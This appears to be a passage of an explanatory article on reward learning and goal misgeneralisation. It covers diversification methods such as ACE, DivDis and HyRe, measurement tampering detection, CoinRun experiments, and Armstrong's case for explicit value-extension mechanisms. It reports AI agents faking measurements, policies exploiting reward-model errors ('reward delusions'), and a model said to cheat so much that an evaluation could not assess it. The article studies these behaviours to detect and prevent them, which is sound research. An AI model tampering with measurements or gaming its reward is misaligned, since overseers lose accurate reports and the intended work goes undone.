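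Reweighting helped only modestly in a test on real preferences, where the heads did not cover the target. People had compared answers either for helpfulness or for harmlessness. With equal weights, the ensemble predicted 50.9% of the harmlessness choices, about the same as guessing. Reweighting with HyRe raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the model on harmlessness data raised it to 73.3%. But fine-tuning cut accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%, while reweighting kept it at 64.2%. Reweighting also made no real difference on four datasets of reviews, online comments, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The researchers attribute this to changes in the data that their heads did not capture.

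The choice of which examples to label mattered little. With five labels, random selection gave 87.0% on RewardBench and selecting for disagreement gave 87.1%. But in DivDis's test on digits and vehicles, one well-chosen label was as useful as many random ones. An informative example to label is easy to find when two heads follow different features, but probably not when 100 heads differ in many small ways.

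### Is the outcome good, or does it only look good?

Measurement tampering detection is closer to the original problem of two completely correlated goals. A detector has to distinguish genuinely good outcomes from ones that an AI agent has faked, and the measurements are reliable only in the trusted training data.

Daniels and colleagues used two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They averaged the results over eight random seeds. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random real good outcome above a random fake. For example, two real outcomes and two fakes form four real-fake pairs, and a detector that orders three of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

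The best method on both datasets was a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal state to recognize untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict one another, as they may when an agent fakes only some of them. ACE scored below the probe on both datasets, though by no more than 0.01 on Diamond in a Vault. DivDis scored below ACE on both, especially on Generated Stories, but above the two simpler baselines. One baseline learned only from trusted data, and the other predicted whether all the measurements would look good.

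The set-up helped ACE somewhat, because its lower bound of 0.1 matched the share of fakes in the untrusted data and the researchers specified which way the heads could disagree. DivDis had no equivalent setting for the share of fakes.

The probe also had an advantage, because it used the separate measurements and ACE did not. An agent that faked every measurement consistently would leave no contradictions for the probe to learn from. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE might be useful in that case, but both of their datasets contain such contradictions. Comparisons with older scores also need care, because the probe scored 0.985 and 0.961 here but only 0.95 and 0.86 in the original benchmark. The researchers suspect that differences in the starting network explain the gap.

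### Ranking answers without training on the chosen head

The tampering tests apply the detectors to finished records, and no agent tries to fool them while they are in use. Most of the HyRe tests likewise involve choosing the better of two existing answers. HyRe came closest to guiding behaviour in a best-of-n test on summaries, where equal weights won 61.4% of comparisons. One label lowered the win rate to 60.0%, and 16 labels raised it to 63.5%. The labels changed which summary was selected, but not the model that wrote the summaries.

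Eisenstein et al. and Ahmed et al. did train language models with reinforcement learning, but they used the combined score of several reward models and did not use a person's answers to choose one hypothesis. None of these experiments therefore repeats the full CoinRun sequence of learning separate hypotheses, choosing one and training an agent on it. A head that ranks existing answers well may still overrate answers that no model has yet written, and a policy trained on that head would be rewarded for producing them.

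## What carries over to sequential decisions and what breaks

ACE's reward classifier for CoinRun takes two frames and an action as input and labels them "rewarded" or "unrewarded". This task is much like distinguishing huskies from lions in photographs, and most of what researchers learned from image classification still applies. Problems arise when an agent acts on the chosen hypothesis, because its actions then determine which situations it encounters next.

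### What carries over

Several heads can fit rewards as easily as they fit image labels. The DivDis, D-BAT and ACE losses don't require images as input, and in CoinRun the approach produced a coin hypothesis and a wall hypothesis from rewards consistent with both.

The need for unlabelled data carries over too. On images of digits and vehicles, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT falls to chance as images on which the two rules conflict disappear from the unlabelled set. A penalty on agreement cannot separate two rules that agree on every image. An agent that explored only ordinary CoinRun levels would have the same problem, however long it played.

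Choosing among the candidates at the end also carries over, and it still needs little extra information. Lee and colleagues credit their small set of diverse functions for how quickly DivDis learns from a few extra examples, and in CoinRun a single answer was enough. But an answer only helps if one of the candidates is right, and Armstrong said in the AXRP interview that getting the right hypothesis onto the list is one of the bigger challenges. He described asking a person as a stopgap for systems much less capable than people.

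| Setting | What makes the hypotheses differ | What settles the choice | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Disagreement on unlabelled images | A few labels | Classifying images |
| ACE in CoinRun | Steps from 50 explored levels | One choice between two images | Reward for further training |
| Imitation with hidden variables | Hiding different inputs | Episode rewards or expert answers | Choosing actions |
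| HyRe's reward heads | Fixed random functions | A few labelled comparisons | Ranking existing answers |

CoinRun is the only case in the table where researchers then trained a policy to score highly on the hypothesis they chose. Several of the problems below come from that extra step.

### The agent collects its own unlabelled data

Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate over a fixed set of unlabelled examples. For an agent, the set depends on how it explores. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the wall and coin hypotheses, and $d_\pi$ is the distribution of steps that an exploring policy π produces, the mix rate is

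$$r(\pi) = \Pr_{x \sim d_\pi}\left[R_0(x) \neq R_1(x)\right]$$

Collecting more photographs from the same source barely changes their mix rate, but more exploration by the same agent can lower the mix rate of its data. In ACE's 50-step runs, up to 4% of the steps could conflict. If the agent misses the coin and jumps against the wall until the level times out at 1,000 steps, only its first arrival at the wall is a conflict, so the rate is 0.1%. Saving only the start of each level may therefore have helped ACE, provided the agent got far enough to meet a coin.

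ACE's lower bound is harder to set in reinforcement learning. An engineer who tunes it for one exploration policy may have to tune it again after changing the policy, the length of the runs or the layout of the levels. A less skilled policy also gets into unusual situations unrelated to the goal, such as falling into lava in odd places, and the heads could learn to disagree about those.

Rewards are also rare in the labelled data. If a level takes 100 steps and only the last one earns a reward, a head that always predicts "unrewarded" is 99% accurate but useless. An engineer can easily fix this by using the labels to discard most of the unrewarded steps. In the unlabelled set, an engineer could instead keep only the steps that at least one head flags as possibly rewarded. If 500 steps remained and 100 were conflicts, the mix rate would rise to 20%. But early in training both heads may fail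 to detect a coin in mid-level, and this filter would then discard the examples that could train them to detect it.

A better remedy may be to alternate exploration with training, sending the agent back to places where the heads have begun to differ. ReQueST uses a similar idea in its search for informative paths. Armstrong and colleagues describe a single round of exploration, so the CoinRun result does not show whether repeated rounds would help. Repeated rounds could also amplify the first difference that appears, which may be irrelevant.

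### Levels end at the coin

A CoinRun level ends when the character touches the coin, so no level, labelled or unlabelled, shows what would happen afterwards. "Get the coin" and "get the coin, then run to the wall" both fit every step of every level, even if the coin is moved. The two goals would lead to different behaviour in a version where play continued after the coin, but no amount of exploration under the original rule could distinguish them.

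Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from Amin and Singh. Representational unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions rank policies the same way in every situation, as when one is double the other. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when some situation would separate the two rewards, but the agent has not met it. Moving the coin creates such a situation for "coin" and "wall". Separating "coin" from "coin, then wall" requires a level that continues after the agent reaches the coin.

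Armstrong and colleagues define the wall goal as a reward for the first arrival at the right-hand end, but a classifier given two frames cannot detect whether the character has been there before. This never mattered in training, because reaching the coin beside the wall ended the level. With the coin elsewhere, the character can step away from the wall and return, and the wall head may give a reward each time.

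If researchers can edit the game's code, they can easily fix both gaps by letting exploration levels continue after the agent reaches the coin and by adding a memory of past rewards to the reward model's input. But they have to suspect the problem first, as Langosco and colleagues did when they made the end wall permeable and found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

### Averaging in a corridor

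Averaging two heads in a classifier affects only its answer for one image. An agent that averages two rewards also has to decide which goal to pursue first, and that choice can depend on when the episode ends.

Suppose a corridor has ten cells, numbered from the left. The agent starts in cell 5, the coin is in cell 2 and the wall is at cell 10. Each hypothesis gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches that hypothesis's goal, so the average of the two rewards gives 0.5 for each goal. The discount is 0.9 per step, which multiplies a reward that arrives after d steps by $0.9^d$.

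Suppose that the episode continues after the coin. Going to the coin takes 3 steps, and going from there to the wall takes another 8. Going to the wall takes 5 steps, and returning to the coin takes another 8. The two returns are

$$\text{coin first: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^{3} + 0.9^{11}\right) = 0.521$$

$$\text{wall first: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^{5} + 0.9^{13}\right) = 0.422$$

The agent should take the coin first, unless touching the coin ends the episode. In that case, it can't collect the half point for the wall afterwards, and the return for coin first drops to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9^3 = 0.365$. Wall first still returns 0.422, so it becomes the better order, even though neither reward hypothesis has changed.

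An agent that goes to the wall first still reaches the coin, but in 13 steps instead of 3. If each step carried a 2% risk of death, going to the wall first would still be the better plan under the averaged reward, but it would lower the chance of reaching the coin from 94% to 77%. Longer trips may be one reason the prudent agent in CoinRun collected fewer coins than the agent trained on the coin hypothesis alone.

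The order also depends on the discount, the hypothesis weights and the heads' confidence, none of which were chosen to set it. When the coin ends the episode, coin first becomes the better plan again if the discount is below about 0.87 or the coin hypothesis gets more than about 55% of the weight. Coin first is also better if the coin head gives its goal a reward of 0.95 and the wall head gives its goal only 0.7, with returns of 0.346 for coin first and 0.327 for wall first.

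A wall head that gives a reward on every arrival would do more damage. The agent could step away from the wall and back forever, for a return of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^{5} + 0.9^{7} + 0.9^{9} + \cdots\right) = 1.55$$

It would then have no reason to fetch the coin. The prudent agent collected more coins than the standard agent, so it probably did not usually behave this way.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested a more conservative mixture that adds the logarithms of the values, which in the corridor would be the returns under each hypothesis. Doubling one head's rewards would then add the same constant to every plan's score, so the ranking of plans would not change. If the agent took the coin first, the episode would end with a return of zero under the wall hypothesis. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent would always go to the wall first. This mixture is more predictable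 than a plain average, but it makes the agent take the long route however likely the coin hypothesis is.

Armstrong called such mixtures a placeholder rather than a full method, and said they do not really work for strictly opposed values. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a person who wants a high bank balance and a hypothesis that this preference will reverse at some future date. After that date, the original and reversed preferences have nothing in common to trade off.

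This matters especially for D-BAT, which trains its models to contradict each other on every unlabelled example. If one model gives a step a reward of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, as it would be for every other step. The agent would then earn more by prolonging the episode than by ending it, so it would avoid the coin.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two image classifiers that give different labels to a photograph cannot both be right about it. Two reward functions can give different numbers at nearly every step and still have the same best policy. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It starts from a reward $R_1$ and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the episode has ended, and defines

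$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the state that follows s. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number divided by 10. The shaping then adds 0.04 to the reward for a first step right and subtracts 0.14 from the reward for a first step left. Judged one step at a time, this looks like a reward for going right, but an agent with the coin hypothesis should still go left.

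Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes are harmless in this sense. $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ if and only if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \leq \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from state s under $R_2$. The condition says that actions which were optimal before still achieve that return, and that all others fall short. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same result for an expert who takes every optimal action with some probability. Observing such an expert could never reveal which of these rewards is the true one.

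Diversification can therefore produce reward heads that disagree but lead to the same behaviour. Let Φ be zero in every state that occurs in the training levels and vary freely in states where the coin is somewhere else. $R_1$ and $R_2$ then fit all the labels and differ on many unlabelled steps, but send the agent to the same place. ACE trains its heads to give confident yes-or-no outputs, which excludes most fractional differences of this kind, but harmless disagreements remain possible. For example, on the unlabelled levels, one head might reward reaching the last platform before the wall and the other reaching the wall, and both would send the agent right.

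In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on the true rewards along an expert's paths through a small grid world. The agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The model learned to output 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 when none was, which works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers removed the block from the picture, the model gave nearly full reward even though the agent had not covered the goal.

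Michaud and colleagues then put goal blocks in both corners. The learned reward for reaching a goal fell to about 0, because the other block was still visible, and the learned reward elsewhere was slightly negative. Agents trained on this distorted reward still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one. The best behaviour was the same, although nearly all the reward values had changed. The paper also describes a hypothetical object that deletes all the goal blocks when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it and earn no true reward.

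Reward functions can also agree in training and differ later. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time and on the ground half the time. A reward of 1 for the ledge and a reward of 1 for the ground both average 0.5 per jump, so an agent has no reason to treat them differently. If a new version of the game makes every jump land on the ledge, the first reward averages 1 and the second averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a learner cannot distinguish such rewards, its learned reward can take any average value for an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

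ACE had better data than that theorem assumes, because each step of the labelled levels came with its own reward. But those labels didn't determine the reward in situations that never arise in those levels, such as touching a coin halfway along. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward mostly depends on the learning method's biases. The unlabelled levels and the person's answer have to supply the missing information.

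Comparing what agents do under each hypothesis would be a more direct test than comparing rewards. Researchers could take an agent that can already play, train one copy on each head for 100,000 steps, and show a person videos of both. If both copies run to the wall, there is no real choice between the heads. Michaud and colleagues discuss EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and rescaling. There it is used to compare a learned reward with a known true one, but something similar might replace step-by-step disagreement in a diversification loss. The loss would then penalize heads for being equivalent up to shaping and rescaling, rather than for having the same outputs.

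### A policy seeks out the head's mistakes

Once a person has chosen a head, the agent trains to maximize the reward that head assigns. Some of that reward may come from situations where the head is wrong, and training makes the agent visit those situations more often. An image classifier's predictions don't affect which images it receives.

Accuracy on a fixed test set does not limit the damage. Let r be the true reward, $\hat r$ the head's estimate and D the distribution of the test data. For a policy π that visits steps with distribution $d_\pi$,

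$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[|\hat r - r|\right] \leq C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[|\hat r - r|\right], \qquad C = \max_x \frac{d_\pi(x)}{D(x)}$$

Suppose a head scores every situation correctly except one, to which it wrongly gives a full point. If that situation makes up one in 10,000 test steps, the head's average error on the test set is 0.0001. If the agent learns to spend half its time there, C is 5,000 and the head's average error is 0.5. If the situation never occurs in the test data, C is infinite and the test doesn't measure the head's error there.

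Even tiny errors can matter when episodes vary in length. A head might give 1 for touching a coin and 0.002 for every ordinary step. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies every step correctly. But a CoinRun level can last 1,000 steps, and at a discount of 0.999 per step, waiting out the whole level is worth about 1.26. Taking a coin 100 steps away is worth about 1.09, including the small rewards on the way, so the agent would earn more reward by never touching the coin. Rounding the head's output to 0 or 1 would fix this, but it wouldn't help where the head is confidently wrong.

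The usual way of testing learned rewards can miss such errors. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside an agent, froze the model, and then used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent could fail even when the original did well. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the original agent for longer while the reward model was learning made that agent better but the new agents worse.

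They suspect the cause was narrow data. As the original agent improved, more of its recorded behaviour came from high-reward situations. This left the model with little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which matters because a new agent starts with bad behaviour. They saw this pattern in one simulated task and did not see a significant effect of the same kind in their small grid worlds.

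One of those grid worlds shows how an agent can end up pursuing a false reward. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Agents rarely left that room during reward learning, so there was little data about the outer room, and the model sometimes gave places there a higher reward than anywhere in the inner room. McKinney and colleagues call these false peaks "reward delusions". With a single reward network, almost as many new agents did substantially worse than the originals as did substantially better. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because their false peaks tended to average out.

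ACE loses that protection when it picks one head. Averaging the coin head with the wall head would not restore it, because the two are meant to represent different goals. Researchers could instead train several copies of the coin hypothesis from different random seeds and average those. This would reduce errors that vary between copies but not errors they share, as is the case when averaging reward models for language.

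The short final training in CoinRun may also have kept the agent from finding and exploiting an error in the head, since 100,000 steps amount to as few as 100 full-length levels. With more training, the agent might collect some of the coins it missed, or its behavior might reveal that the head was flawed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function, then retrains agents from new random seeds on the corrected version. The new agents performed almost optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic simulations. In glucose monitoring, however, performance fell when training ran for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as the repair.

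A more thorough remedy is to keep checking the reward as the policy changes. Researchers could collect the steps that the new policy visits, add them to the unlabelled set, retrain the heads and ask the person again. This would require more than one answer from the person, but the questions would be about steps the policy actually visits.

### Whether explicit methods are needed

All these remedies assume that designers should build a mechanism for extending goals to new situations, as Armstrong argued in 2026. In his view, an aligned AI will face decisions that no person has faced, and must extend human values to them much as people would. He contrasts this with the common approaches of having people correct the system whenever it goes wrong, and of making models larger or training them on more data. When people correct the system, they supply the judgement it failed to reach. Armstrong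 sees no reason to expect that enough corrections will teach it to generalize correctly, or that it will learn this before it learns to deceive.

He also thinks that values differ from facts in a way that more data cannot fix. A system can test a belief about physics against the world and drop a concept that does not help, but it cannot test a goal this way. In CoinRun, for example, an agent could explore the unlabelled levels forever and learn everything about how they work without finding any evidence that the goal is the coin rather than the wall.

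A commenter on Aligned AI's CoinRun post took nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can reliably do science and engineering and so improve itself. Doing science requires noticing when an old model stops fitting, forming rival hypotheses and finding experiments to separate them. If an agent with those skills met a coin in the middle of a level, it would see that its past rewards fit two goals, give the two roughly equal probability, and then try each or ask a person. The commenter thought an agent without those skills would be less dangerous, with exceptions such as one that controls weapons or is superhumanly persuasive.

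The suggestion to try each goal would not work in Aligned AI's version of the game, where neither attempt earns a reward, but asking a person would. The commenter is probably right that a capable system could form the hypotheses. A general model that can read screenshots might well list both "coin" and "right-hand end" after seeing a few training levels, with no special loss function. Armstrong said in 2022 that getting good candidates was most of the difficulty.

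His 2026 argument can serve as a reply to this comment, although he did not write it as one. A system may work out which values people wanted it to have and still follow different ones. The commenter's agent asks which goal is correct because it already aims to pursue the goal its designers intended. A standard CoinRun agent lacks that aim. Its policy is to run to the right, and a better understanding of the game would not by itself make it turn back.

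Armstrong therefore wants the mechanism to be part of the system's goals from the start. The CoinRun agent received the coin hypothesis only after training on the ordinary reward for 200 million steps, so the experiment corrected a goal late and did not test this proposal. It does show one advantage of an explicit method, which is that the chosen hypothesis becomes the reward for further training. But even a correct reward does not guarantee a correct goal, since the standard agent trained on the true reward and still learned to run to the right. The ACE agent's final training could teach the difference between the coin and the wall because it took place on levels where they were apart.

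Part of the disagreement is about how well current AI generalizes. Armstrong believes that language models lack what he calls "strong generalization", the mix of abilities that lets people pursue an objective in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is going on. He sees their benchmark success as skilled recombination of training data, and argues that self-driving cars still need human oversight because they cannot handle novelty consistently. Readers disputed these judgements. One agreed that language models generalize worse than people, but said that many people overestimate the gap.

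Armstrong says his programme does not depend on being right about this. If models do begin to generalize strongly, he thinks the work becomes more urgent, because designers would have to build in the right way of extending values before the models became much more capable. Another reader, who doubted that his plan could be verified, described recent models that seem to pursue task success in the narrowest sense, including one that cheated so much that the evaluation group METR could not assess it. If that description is accurate, it is evidence against the commenter's hope that capable systems will work out their goals without help, but it does not show that an explicit method would do better.
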